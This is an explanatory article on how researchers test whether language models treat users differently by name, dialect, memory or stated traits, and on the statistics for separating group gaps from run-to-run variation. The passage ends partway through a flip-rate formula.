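# Do language models treat different users consistently and fairly? How it is tested and how gaps are reduced

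## What it means to treat users consistently and fairly

Language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text. People use them to look things up, get advice, learn, and comment on or grade other people's work. Whether a model treats people consistently and fairly depends on how its reply changes, if at all, when the request stays the same but the person making it, or the person it describes, is different.

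Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, gave four models the same 600 eighth-grade essays with different descriptions of the student and asked for comments that would help the student revise. With no description, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced comments such as "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." When one added sentence described the student as an English language learner, its typical comments were more like "Remember to capitalize 'I' when you use it to refer to yourself." Across the whole set of essays, the comments moved from argument toward grammar.

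There are two possible innocent explanations. The model might have mentioned capital letters on a second try regardless of the label, or a learner of English might really need help with them.

The first explanation is plausible because language models generate text partly at random. A model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The same question asked twice can therefore get two different answers. A setting called temperature controls how readily the program picks less likely tokens. At zero, it should always pick the most likely one, but according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services still do not return the same answer every time. Differences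 between responses to exactly the same input are called run-to-run variation.

The input is usually longer than what the user typed. The company that runs a chatbot puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. Many chatbots also add notes from memory, a feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives a name, a favorite color and dietary preferences as examples of what ChatGPT can keep. A sample prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains general instructions to the assistant and a request to personalize where relevant, followed by the twenty stored memories most similar to the question. All of this reaches the model as text, and any of it can shift the probabilities. An identity cue is anything in that text that suggests who a person is, such as a name, a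 stated trait, a dialect or an old conversation.

### Consistency and equity

A model can easily be consistent without being equitable, or the reverse. Consistency means giving materially the same response when a request is repeated, reworded or sent by another person. Equity means that responses serve different groups equally well, which can require different wording.

A harsh grader might give the same essay 58 on Monday, 74 on Tuesday and 63 on Wednesday, whoever wrote it. This grader is unreliable but favors no group, since over many essays everybody loses the same number of points on average. Another grader might give an essay 70 every time, but 64 every time if the cover sheet describes the student as learning English. Regrading either version a hundred times would not reveal this difference, which appears only when the cover sheet is changed.

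A service can pass every consistency check and still be unfair. A university help desk that answers every applicant with the same paragraph of dense administrative English poorly serves those who read English slowly.

Philosophers disagree about whether erratic treatment is unfair if it falls on everyone alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Creel and Hellman's argument that arbitrariness becomes a moral problem only when the same arbitrary system decides everywhere, because a person it misjudges once then loses every opportunity of that kind. This concern applies more to a model that thousands of schools license than to one inconsistent teacher.

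### The person asking and the person judged

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of how users' names affect ChatGPT's answers, distinguishes two kinds of fairness. First-person fairness is fairness toward the person using the chatbot. Third-person fairness is fairness toward people whom the user judges with the model's help, such as loan applicants or defendants. When a student uses a chatbot as a tutor, first-person fairness applies, but when a teacher or school uses one to grade the student's work, the student is owed third-person fairness.

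When a model assesses someone, it usually produces a decision, so researchers can count passes and failures. A tutoring session produces only text, and Eloundou and colleagues note that several standard statistical definitions of fairness apply only to classification. A user being tutored can also see the answer, object to it and ask again, while a student being assessed may never learn what the prompt said.

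Feedback that a teacher requests about a student resembles both grading and tutoring. Like someone being graded, the student did not write the request or choose the label in it, but the comments address the student as "you" and are meant to help that student write better, as a tutor's would. A tester has to check whether the comments judge the work fairly and whether they teach as much to students with one label as to students with another.

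### Counterfactual fairness and its rivals

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair toward an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. In slightly simplified notation:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, such as race; X is everything else known about the person; Ŷ is the system's output; and the arrow means "had A been set to". The equation compares probabilities, which suits a language model that samples its answers.

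Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer to show why hiding an attribute such as race from a system is not enough. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges that group even though it never considers race. In the counterfactual world that Kusner and colleagues describe, changing a person's race also changes whatever race causes, including the color of their car.

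In a counterfactual test of a language model, the tester sends the same request several times, changing only the identity cue, and compares the responses. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI cite as a precedent a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications. Applications with white-sounding names had a callback rate 50% higher than those with distinctly black-sounding names. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names misses any bias tied to how different groups write and what they write about. For example, a tester who changes the name on a student's essay leaves the text the same, although a student who had grown up in another group might have written a different essay.

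The two main rival definitions are equal average outcomes, also called demographic parity, and equal error rates. Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group gets the good result. Equal error rates require that, among people who deserve the good result, the same share of each group misses it, and that, among people who do not deserve it, the same share of each group gets it.

A grader can meet one of these criteria and fail another. In an invented example, careful human markers read 100 essays from each of two groups and find 80 good enough to pass in Group A and 50 in Group B, perhaps because Group B's schools have been short of English teachers. Three automatic graders then mark the same essays, each with the student's group on the cover sheet. The even grader ignores the cover sheet and gets one essay in ten wrong. The quota grader lowers the pass mark for Group B until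 both groups have the same number of passes. The dialect grader also ignores the cover sheet, but takes off points for a dialect common in Group B.

| Grader | Passes (A / B) | Good essays failed (A / B) | Weak essays passed (A / B) | Does a new cover sheet change any result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 74 / 50 | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | No |
| Quota | 74 / 74 | 10% / 0% | 10% / 48% | Yes |
| Dialect | 74 / 40 | 10% / 30% | 10% / 10% | No |

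The even grader passes the counterfactual test and has equal error rates, but its average outcomes differ by 24 points. The quota grader equalizes the averages but fails the other tests. The dialect grader is the most worrying because it wrongly fails good essays from Group B at three times the rate for Group A, yet it would pass a test that only swaps cover sheets. If its makers let it read the cover sheet to cancel the dialect penalty, its error rates become equal, but it starts to fail the counterfactual test. So a failed test is a reason to look closer, but a grader can pass a test and still be unfair.

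Under the stricter definition of Kusner and colleagues, the dialect grader rightly fails, because dialect depends on the group. But the even grader also fails if essay quality depends on which schools the group attended. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) gives the consequence in its title. If a system can't use anything that group membership has caused, the information left will tend to look the same in both groups, and so will the results.

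Fairness criteria can conflict. Another criterion, predictive parity, requires that a pass be equally likely to indicate a good essay in both groups. The even grader doesn't meet it, because 72 of its 74 passes in Group A went to good essays (97%), compared with 45 of 50 in Group B (90%). This conflict came to light in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the theorem that followed, which shows that when the underlying rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can have both equal error rates and predictive parity.

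Which criterion to use depends on what the model's output can be compared with. A chatbot's advice often has no agreed right answer, so errors can't be counted and the counterfactual test is usually the most practical choice. When a model grades work, its grades can be compared with human marks, so a tester should also check error rates.

### When a difference is justified

A model can fairly give simpler English to a learner who asks for it. It would be unfair to give the same reply to someone who asked the same question in fluent English, if the model simplified it because of the name on the account. The model would then be guessing what people with such names need. Even when a learner asks for simpler English, equity requires the reply to keep details such as the deadline, the dose and the exceptions.

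Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested the line between personalization and stereotyping in *Stereotype or Personalization?*. Their simulated users asked chatbots where to study or live. Some wrote "keep in mind, I am Black", which invites the system to take race into account. Others only mentioned an activity or organization that people associate with a racial group. The recommendations shifted toward the group in both cases, but less when users did not state their race. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that listen to speech, draws from that work a strict rule that personalization is appropriate only when the user explicitly requests it.

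That rule is easy to test but too strict for some cases, because the facts sometimes differ between groups. The military draft in the United States applies only to men. An American shop that bans headwear at work may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed a fair model ignores group differences. In half of their own 16,000 questions, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike, so a model that always or never distinguishes does badly. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often fail such questions by falling back on equal treatment as a shortcut. Making models identify the relevant difference before deciding improved results significantly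 across four benchmarks and ten models.

There are good reasons for personalization beyond the legal ones. Students prefer comments that show some knowledge of their work, and Tan and colleagues, though critical of the feedback they collected, think that adapting to a student may be better than "pedagogical 'blindness'". Giving everyone the same response also means tailoring it to a default user. When Kantharuban and colleagues removed every sign of identity, the recommendations were close to those that White users received, so other users had to reveal more about themselves to get equally suitable suggestions.

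None of this justifies inferring what people need from the group they seem to belong to. Suppose 30 in 100 users with a certain kind of surname would like simpler English, against 10 in 100 of everyone else. The association is strong, but a model that acts on it gives 70 of those 100 users something they did not want, when it could have asked them. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. For five of seven models, a demographic profile of the user raised average alignment accuracy, by up to 0.27, but only by making the responses to people with similar profiles more alike. Real conversation history partly offset this effect, which is some reason to rely on what a person has said rather than on their demographic profile.

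Ordinary people seem to draw the line in roughly the same place, though not all of them agree. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, asked 491 Americans whether automatic reply suggestions should adapt to cues in a message. Respondents accepted adaptation to writing style more readily than adaptation to names, and were split over dialect. Supporters wanted replies to sound natural and respect cultural differences, while opponents worried that the system would make false assumptions, and some found adaptation "creepy" even when the system guessed correctly.

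### Three kinds of harm

An unjustified difference in treatment can do harm through worse service, reduced availability of resources, or stereotyping. The fairness principle in Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* touches on all three.

Worse service is the most common worry in first-person use, and it can be hard to notice. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gives the example of two users who ask for career advice. Neither is refused and both get similar facts, but one reply sounds less confident, so that user may be less willing to act on it. Sometimes users get no service. Lucy and colleagues found that, for most country names, messages containing the name got no reply suggestions, apparently because of filters meant to prevent offense.

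People can lose opportunities, which researchers call allocational harm, when a model's output helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place in an advanced class. This is the usual danger in third-person use, but advice can have the same effect if the model steers one applicant away from a college it would have recommended to another.

Stereotyping, or representational harm, can occur even when a model makes no decision about a user and its answers are no less accurate. For example, a chatbot might suggest nursing to Mary and medicine to John, and both suggestions may be sound and well written. Some scholars consider such results unfair even when the generalization behind them is statistically true.

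One kind of harm can also turn into another when the setting changes. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. In a dictation app, these mistakes mean poor service, but in a courtroom they can enter the official transcript, which a judge may rely on.

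## How a model learns who is asking, and how to reproduce that in a test

Cues about a user's identity can reach a model in several ways. To test whether identity changes the model's answers, a tester has to reproduce one of them, and that choice can affect the results as much as the identity does.

### What a model can see

A model learns who a person is most directly when the prompt states a trait. For example, a user might mention being a Black woman or a retired nurse, or a teacher might note that a student is learning English.

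A model can learn a user's name from their account, a signature or the top of an essay. The name suggests gender and ethnicity, and often social class. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), a chatbot with memory disabled can often still see the user's full name, general location and some data about how they use the service.

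ChatGPT draws on earlier conversations as well as the facts a user has asked it to remember. A workplace mentioned in one chat may therefore influence the reply when the user asks in another how to vote.

An earlier conversation can hint at a user's identity even if it mentions no personal traits. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) placed people's old chatbot conversations before new questions. One example, used to represent a Black male user, opens with a question about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power.

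Dialect is part of the request itself, so a user can't easily leave it out. In one of Tonneau and colleagues' medical questions, "I have had unexplained weight loss" becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss" in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Writing errors are also part of the request, but a tester should not use them as a substitute for dialect. AAVE has its own grammar, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has over 30 million speakers. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), Yang compared the effects of dialect and typing errors on reasoning problems. Rewriting the problems in AAVE lowered models' accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while typing noise and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23. Yang made the noise by swapping, dropping and adding letters and scattering capitals at random.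 The more regular mistakes of people learning English may have a different effect.

When a model accepts speech, its input also includes the speaker's accent. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which everyone read the same script, yet Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than Americans and Britons.

### Why a cue changes the answer

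One explanation is that models pick up associations from their training text. If people write differently about some groups, or in reply to them, a model trained to predict that text will learn those differences, and a cue to the user's group will then make some continuations more likely.

Yang's measurements show that dialect affects models even before post-training. Nine base models, which had only been trained to predict text, all gave AAVE lower probability than standard American English. Typically, each token of the AAVE version got a little over half the probability of tokens in the standard version. Yang also compared gradients, the adjustments that training on a document would make to a model's parameters. Two versions of the same problem should produce similar gradients. But on a scale where 1 means identical, the AAVE and standard versions scored 0.35, while two unrelated documents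 in standard English scored 0.57. Yang trained no models, so the study can't identify which texts caused these differences. Unfamiliarity with a dialect could explain why a model makes more mistakes with it, but not why the model would show prejudice, such as by calling the speaker lazy.

A second possibility is that the model forms an internal estimate of who the user is and bases its answer on it. Yang found that a simple classifier could use a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to tell the two dialects apart with at least 99% accuracy in all nine post-trained models tested. Information about the dialect is therefore still present when the model answers. But the classifier may be detecting only differences in wording, not an estimate of the user.

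Tonneau and colleagues came closer to testing this idea by asking models to guess the user's race from the same prompts they had used in their main experiment. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for 99.3% of users whom the prompt explicitly described as Black, but for only 9 to 36% of users with names typical of Black Americans, depending on the list of names, and for under 2% when the cue was an old conversation. When these guesses predicted the advice, they predicted it better than the cue (the description, name or conversation) did. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the guess was associated with a difference of $1,239, and the cue with a statistically insignificant $238.

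OLMo 2, another model in the same study, is a counterexample. It never guessed that an AAVE writer was Black, yet its answers differed more between AAVE and standard English than any other model's. Wording can evidently change an answer even when the model doesn't guess the writer's race. Tonneau and colleagues concede, though, that a model's answer when asked about a user's race may not reflect what it represents internally.

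The third explanation is that post-training rewards agreement with the user. Developers often use a reward model, a separate model that estimates how good a response is, to steer the chatbot toward responses people like. If people like responses that agree with them, a chatbot can score higher by inferring a user's views and leaning toward them. This explanation has the weakest evidence of the three. The Princeton audit described below found that political answers leaned toward the user's party, as this explanation predicts, but notes about a user's interests could also change an answer's emphasis without any reward for agreement.

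Reward models' scores do change with who seems to be asking, though not in a consistent direction. Yang gave ten reward models the same problems and correct answers, with each problem written in both standard English and AAVE. Eight scored the two versions differently. On average, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for AAVE on logic and planning problems, but the effects were small. Testing the explanation properly would require giving the same cues to one model before and after it was trained on people's preferences.

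### Dialect prejudice, from telephones to language models

The evidence for learned associations is strongest for dialect, and researchers studied dialect prejudice in people long before chatbots existed. In *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes*, Baugh traces the first discoveries to the National Fair Housing Alliance's checks on American landlords. The Alliance had been sending testers to view rental properties in person, and minority testers routinely fared worse. When testers telephoned instead, landlords turned away minority callers far more often than white callers, even though they could only hear them.

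Linguists devised the matched guise technique in the 1960s to isolate the effect of a speaker's accent. Listeners rate recordings of the same person saying the same thing in different accents. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by giving it the same sentence in two dialects, asking what the speaker is like, and comparing the probabilities of words such as "reliable" and "shady".

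A 2024 paper in *Nature* drew wide attention to dialect prejudice in language models. According to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, the paper found that models linked speakers of African American English with words such as "dirty" and "lazy", and were more likely to match them with less prestigious jobs. This covert prejudice grew as models became less openly racist. A test that only asks a model directly about Black people could therefore show progress even as the model treats people who write in the dialect worse.

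Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji's *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, from Dalhousie University in Canada, is the most recent large study of this kind. It won a best paper award at an AI ethics conference in October 2026. The title refers to the biblical story in which guards at a river crossing identified their enemies by how they pronounced "shibboleth". According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four varieties of English, and gave them to ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models made more than half a million scored judgments of the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate, so that the researchers could see whether bias changes as the relationship gets closer.

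Earlier work had mostly compared standard American English with AAVE, which differ both in prestige and in the race people associate with them. Abdullah and Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, a high-prestige and a low-prestige variety that both come from a Black population. If a model rates only the Pidgin lower, race alone can't be the reason. Abdullah and Orji found that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

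Smith (2026) interviewed both researchers in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*. Abdullah argued that ordinary testing will miss this bias because it lies in the probabilities of words and not in the finished text. That is a good reason to look at probabilities where a model exposes them, though it leaves open how much of the bias reaches users. Orji is right that only the dialect differs between versions of a sentence, but a dialect signals formality and region as well as race and prestige.

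For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues sent text by native speakers of ten varieties of English to two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The replies defaulted to standard English, and native speakers found stereotyping and other problems in the replies to nonstandard varieties. Wu and colleagues tested six models and found that they were more likely to continue in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English. The pattern may extend to social class. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) reports that four models adapted their style only slightly when they continued text by people of different social status, and imitated the style of higher-status people better.

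A model may also show more prejudice against a dialect when a prompt names it than when a user writes in it, or the reverse. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested both conditions with seven regional dialects and found that every model was biased in both, but more so when the prompt named the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) likewise found that users got better results by sounding like members of a group than by saying that they belonged to it. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found little bias when a group was explicitly mentioned. A tester who relied on either cue alone could misjudge how a model treats the group.

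### One group, four cues

Tonneau and colleagues measured how much results differ between such cues. They started from 501 questions about health, pay and the law, and varied the details to make 14,440. One user describes symptoms and asks whether to see a doctor, another has a job offer and asks what salary to request, and another asks whether an employer is breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender, so they could count any gap between groups as bias. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The models could reply only with yes, no or a number, which makes answers easy to compare but leaves out tone and explanation.

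The four types of cue were names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male". The names came from three published lists, and the model received each name or label as a line of simulated memory. The earlier conversations came from two collections of people's exchanges with chatbots. For dialect, GPT-5 nano rewrote each question in AAVE and a native speaker reviewed the results. Of the 14.8 million prompts, only 14,440 were in AAVE, and nearly all the prompts repeated the same questions with hundreds of different names and conversations.

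For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue moved the average answer from the answer with no cue. They then correlated these shifts across questions for pairs of cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues raise and lower the answers to the same questions in the same proportions, while 0 would mean that the effect of one cue does not help predict the effect of the other.

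| Cues for the same racial group | Average correlation of the shifts |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other types of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |

Whether a tester uses names at all therefore matters much more than which list of names they use. Some of the agreement between names and labels may come from their shared memory format.

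By the same calculation, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same. Shifts for the same group correlated at only about 0.66 across different types of cue. Most of a name's effect on the answers was therefore the same whether the name was Tyrone or Scott. A tester who compares answers with and without a name will mainly measure the effect of adding a name, so the comparison has to be between two names.

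Because the groups differ so little, side effects of a cue can decide which group comes out ahead. Suppose a model answers "yes, that's illegal" to 60% of questions with a White name and 58% with a Black name. Suppose it also answers yes more often to short, simple sentences, and treats the questions as simpler when they are rewritten in AAVE. It might then answer yes to 63% of the AAVE questions, against 60% of the originals. The name test would show a 2-point gap against Black users, while the dialect test would show a 3-point gap in their favor.

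Something like this seems to happen in practice. AAVE lowered the questions' reading grade on a standard formula, while earlier conversations raised it. Reading grade predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, though not always in the same direction. On legal questions, harder text made Llama less likely to say yes and OLMo more likely. Topic can have a similar effect. Tonneau and colleagues cite work by Neplenbroek and colleagues in which the topic of an earlier conversation was an important predictor of later advice.

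In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues produced racial gaps in clearly opposite directions, and gender gaps also did so in eight of the nine. An audit using a single cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Names rarely differed from the majority, but dialect did in six of the nine combinations for race. The majority is only a reference point and could itself be wrong.

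The dialect figures also need some caution because the dialect test compares AAVE with an ordinary question that carries no cue, whereas both groups in the name test have a name. Tonneau and colleagues argue that using a White regional dialect instead would have introduced differences in region and class. They also note that Llama and OLMo inferred that nearly all users were White when the question carried no cue.

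The gaps can still be real. If a model gives different legal advice to people who write in AAVE, they get that advice regardless of what a test with names shows. But the finding applies to people who write in AAVE, and a tester can't extend it to all Black users. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that real users would produce and reporting each result separately, along with the range, instead of averaging them. They also advise checking beforehand how strongly the model associates each cue with the group and what else the cue might signal.

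### Programmatic access or real accounts

Tonneau and colleagues reached GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and collect the reply. This makes it possible to test millions of prompts. The tester also controls nearly everything the model receives and can assign any name to any question. But ChatGPT users get the same model with OpenAI's system prompt, moderation filters and their own stored history, and a line of simulated memory imitates only part of this.

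CITP's researchers therefore tested real accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the American midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants first described their politics to the researchers, who did not share these answers with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT about candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not told which answers were personalized, rated the answers from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side).

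The repeats matter because run-to-run variation alone will make an answer with memory differ from one without it. Suppose that two answers to the same question with memory off differ by 0.5 points on average, and that an answer with memory on differs from one with memory off by 0.6. Only the extra 0.1 points can be an effect of memory. With one answer per setting, the researchers would have seen the 0.6 and had no way of knowing how much of it was chance. (How many repeats a test needs is a matter for the next section.)

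In the actual data, answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and tone and sources did not differ substantially. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized, which a user who sees only one answer would have trouble noticing.

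CITP warns that these preliminary numbers may change. The effect is small, but it could understate the full influence of identity, since ChatGPT may still have had a user's name and location with memory off. Switching memory on and off isolates the effect of memory as a whole, but it can't identify which memories mattered. A participant's history might have contained political opinions, or only a job and a hometown.

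Real accounts are also harder to test with, because the tester can't assign identities to people, needs their consent and has to protect their privacy. CITP let participants read every answer and hide parts of it before sharing. For a consumer chatbot with memory, real accounts are still the better way to find out what answers users get, while the API is better for working out why. For a grading tool that a school has built on an API, calling the API with the tool's exact instructions already reproduces the real setting.

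### Choosing a cue

However a tester accesses the system, the cue should match what the system will receive in use. Where possible, both sides of a comparison should have the same format and length.

| Cue | What it represents | What it confounds | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trait | A user who mentions a trait, or a label that someone else adds | Little besides the trait, but an open mention may make the model more cautious | When prompts or records contain such labels; as a clean first test |
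| Name | An account holder, applicant or student | Race, gender and social class together | For accounts, forms and cover sheets; compare names with other names |
| Memory note | A returning user | Interests, job and location; the format of the note | For chatbots with memory; confirm the results in real accounts |
| Earlier conversation | A user partway through a longer exchange | Topic, length and reading level | For tutoring and long chats; keep the topic the same across groups |
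| Dialect | Someone who writes as they speak | Formality, region, reading level and the model's familiarity with the wording | For any service open to the public; have native speakers write or check the text |
| Errors in writing | A hurried typist or a language learner | Clarity of the request and apparent education | For student support and feedback; use errors that real learners make |
| Accent | A caller or a candidate in a spoken test | Recording quality and mistakes in speech recognition | For voice systems; have every speaker read the same script |

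## Telling a group gap from random variation

The responses to the two versions of a request will differ even if the cue has no effect. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found this in a pilot test of a clinical agent, a model that makes a series of decisions about a patient. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, and rerunning the original description changed 5.

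### The procedure

The tester chooses the outcome to measure before seeing any responses. The outcome can be a grade, a yes-or-no decision or something measured from text, such as the net stereotype rate, a bias score for explanations, or word frequencies and embeddings (all explained in later sections). It has to be able to change. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), four models rated patients' pain from cases that included the patients' own ratings. Two of the models copied the patient's number every time, so a description of the patient could not have made any difference. Young and Matthews removed the patients' ratings from the main experiment.

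The tester also has to decide at this stage how large a gap would matter. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that not every difference between responses is unfair, and that the tester has to set the threshold.

The tester next prepares two versions of the same essays or questions that differ only in the cue. Small mistakes can introduce other differences. Bellibatlu and colleagues found they had added a few words to one prompt in their reference version, and had to discard two results that had looked like bias. A tester who uses names also needs several per group. One model in Young and Matthews' study rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on a ten-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's, although both names were meant to signal White men.

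The tester then runs each version several times, in random order, so that any change in the service during the test affects both versions. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an automated audit of hiring software and warns against relying on the audit's results, especially in court, before repeated trials have confirmed them.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeating the test. It removed all variation in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a commercially hosted model's repeated runs still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. A test at temperature zero also examines a different system if the real service samples at random. A cue that raises the probability of a decision from 49% to 51% hardly matters in the real service, but at temperature zero it always changes the decision.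 Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Using the same seed for both versions can remove some of the noise, but Young and Matthews found that doing so made no difference in half of the 22 setups where they could set a seed.

Now the tester can compute the gap. Let Yᵢ(A) be the average outcome for item i over all runs of version A, and Yᵢ(B) the same for version B. The paired gap for that item is

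Dᵢ = Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B)

A positive gap means that version B scored lower. Essays usually differ from each other by much more than a label changes any one of them, and subtracting within each essay removes those differences. With n items, four measures follow:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean paired gap | D̄ = (D₁ + … + Dₙ) / n | Average difference, in the outcome's own units |
| Standardized effect size | d = D̄ / s | The gap relative to s, the standard deviation of scores across items |
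| Flip rate | F = (items with a different decision in A and B) / n | Share of decisions that change, in either direction |
| Excess difference | E = Δ(A,B) − ½[Δ(A,A) + Δ(B,B)] | Between-group difference minus within-group difference |

The excess difference in the last row compares Δ(A,B), the average distance between a response to version A and a response to version B, with Δ(A,A), the average distance between two runs of version A. It works for any outcome with a measure of distance, including text, but it needs at least two runs of each version. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory used a variant of it. Tonneau and colleagues made a similar check by running GPT-5.2 five times on a sample of their prompts. Run-to-run variation was 5 to 18 times smaller than the spread between cues, so chance could not explain the disagreement between names, dialect and other cues.

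The last step is to report an interval. An approximate 95% interval for the mean gap is

D̄ ± 1.96 × SE, where SE = s_D / √n

Here s_D is the standard deviation of the paired gaps, and n is the number of items, not the number of runs. Running one essay a thousand times gives a precise answer only about that essay. Part of Young and Matthews's study had only six cases. To calculate the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the cue had no effect, they reversed the signs of the cases' gaps in every possible combination. Six cases allow only 64 combinations, so the p-value could not fall below 2/64, or 0.031, however often they ran the models. When gaps are very unevenly distributed, a bootstrap gives a better interval. The tester draws whole items at random, with replacement, recomputes the gap, and repeats this thousands of times.

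### A worked example

In this invented example, a school tests an automatic grader on 200 essays, each with and without a note that the student is learning English. The note lowers every essay's grade by exactly 1.2 points out of 100. Grades for an unchanged essay vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points.

With one run per version, the difference between an essay's two grades has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7. The standard error (SE) of the mean gap is 5.7 / √200, or about 0.4, which gives an interval of about 1.2 ± 0.8. The table assumes that the estimate equals the true gap. Its last column shows the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, using the formula 2.80 × SE from Young and Matthews.

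| Essays | Runs per version | Standard error | 95% interval | Smallest gap reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.85 to 1.55 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.26 | −1.3 to 3.7 | 3.5 |

The test with 20 essays would detect the gap only about one time in six. When it did, it would overestimate the gap, because the interval excludes zero only if the estimate is at least about 2.5 points, twice the true gap. Large gaps found in small tests therefore deserve suspicion.

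More essays are usually a better investment than more runs. Here, 1,000 essays graded once per version would be exactly as informative as 200 essays graded five times, but only because the gap is the same for every essay. In general,

SE = √[(τ² + 2σ²/R) / n]

where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation, R is the number of runs per version, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gap from essay to essay. More runs shrink only the second term. If τ were 3, the standard error would be 0.28 with 200 essays and five runs, but 0.20 with 1,000 essays and one run. A sensible design uses as many essays as possible, with two or more runs each to measure the noise. It need not be expensive: Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for more than 37,000 short responses from commercial services.

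Whether 1.2 points matters depends on how the school uses the grades. If grades have a standard deviation of 10 across essays, the standardized effect size is 0.12, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. But suppose the pass mark is 60 and grades without the note follow a bell curve with an average of 65. About 62 of the 200 essays would fail without the note and 70 with it. An essay whose grade averages 61 without the note would fail 40% of the time without it and 52% with it.

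### Counting changed decisions

The flip rate would barely reveal this harm. Grading the 200 essays twice without the note would change about 32 pass-or-fail decisions by chance, and adding the note would change about 34. The harm shows in the direction of the changes, since with the note about 21 essays go from pass to fail and 13 go from fail to pass.

Bellibatlu and colleagues derived the general rule. If a yes-or-no decision has probability p_A in one version and p_B in the other, then

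expected flip rate = average run-to-run flip rate + (p_A − p_B)²

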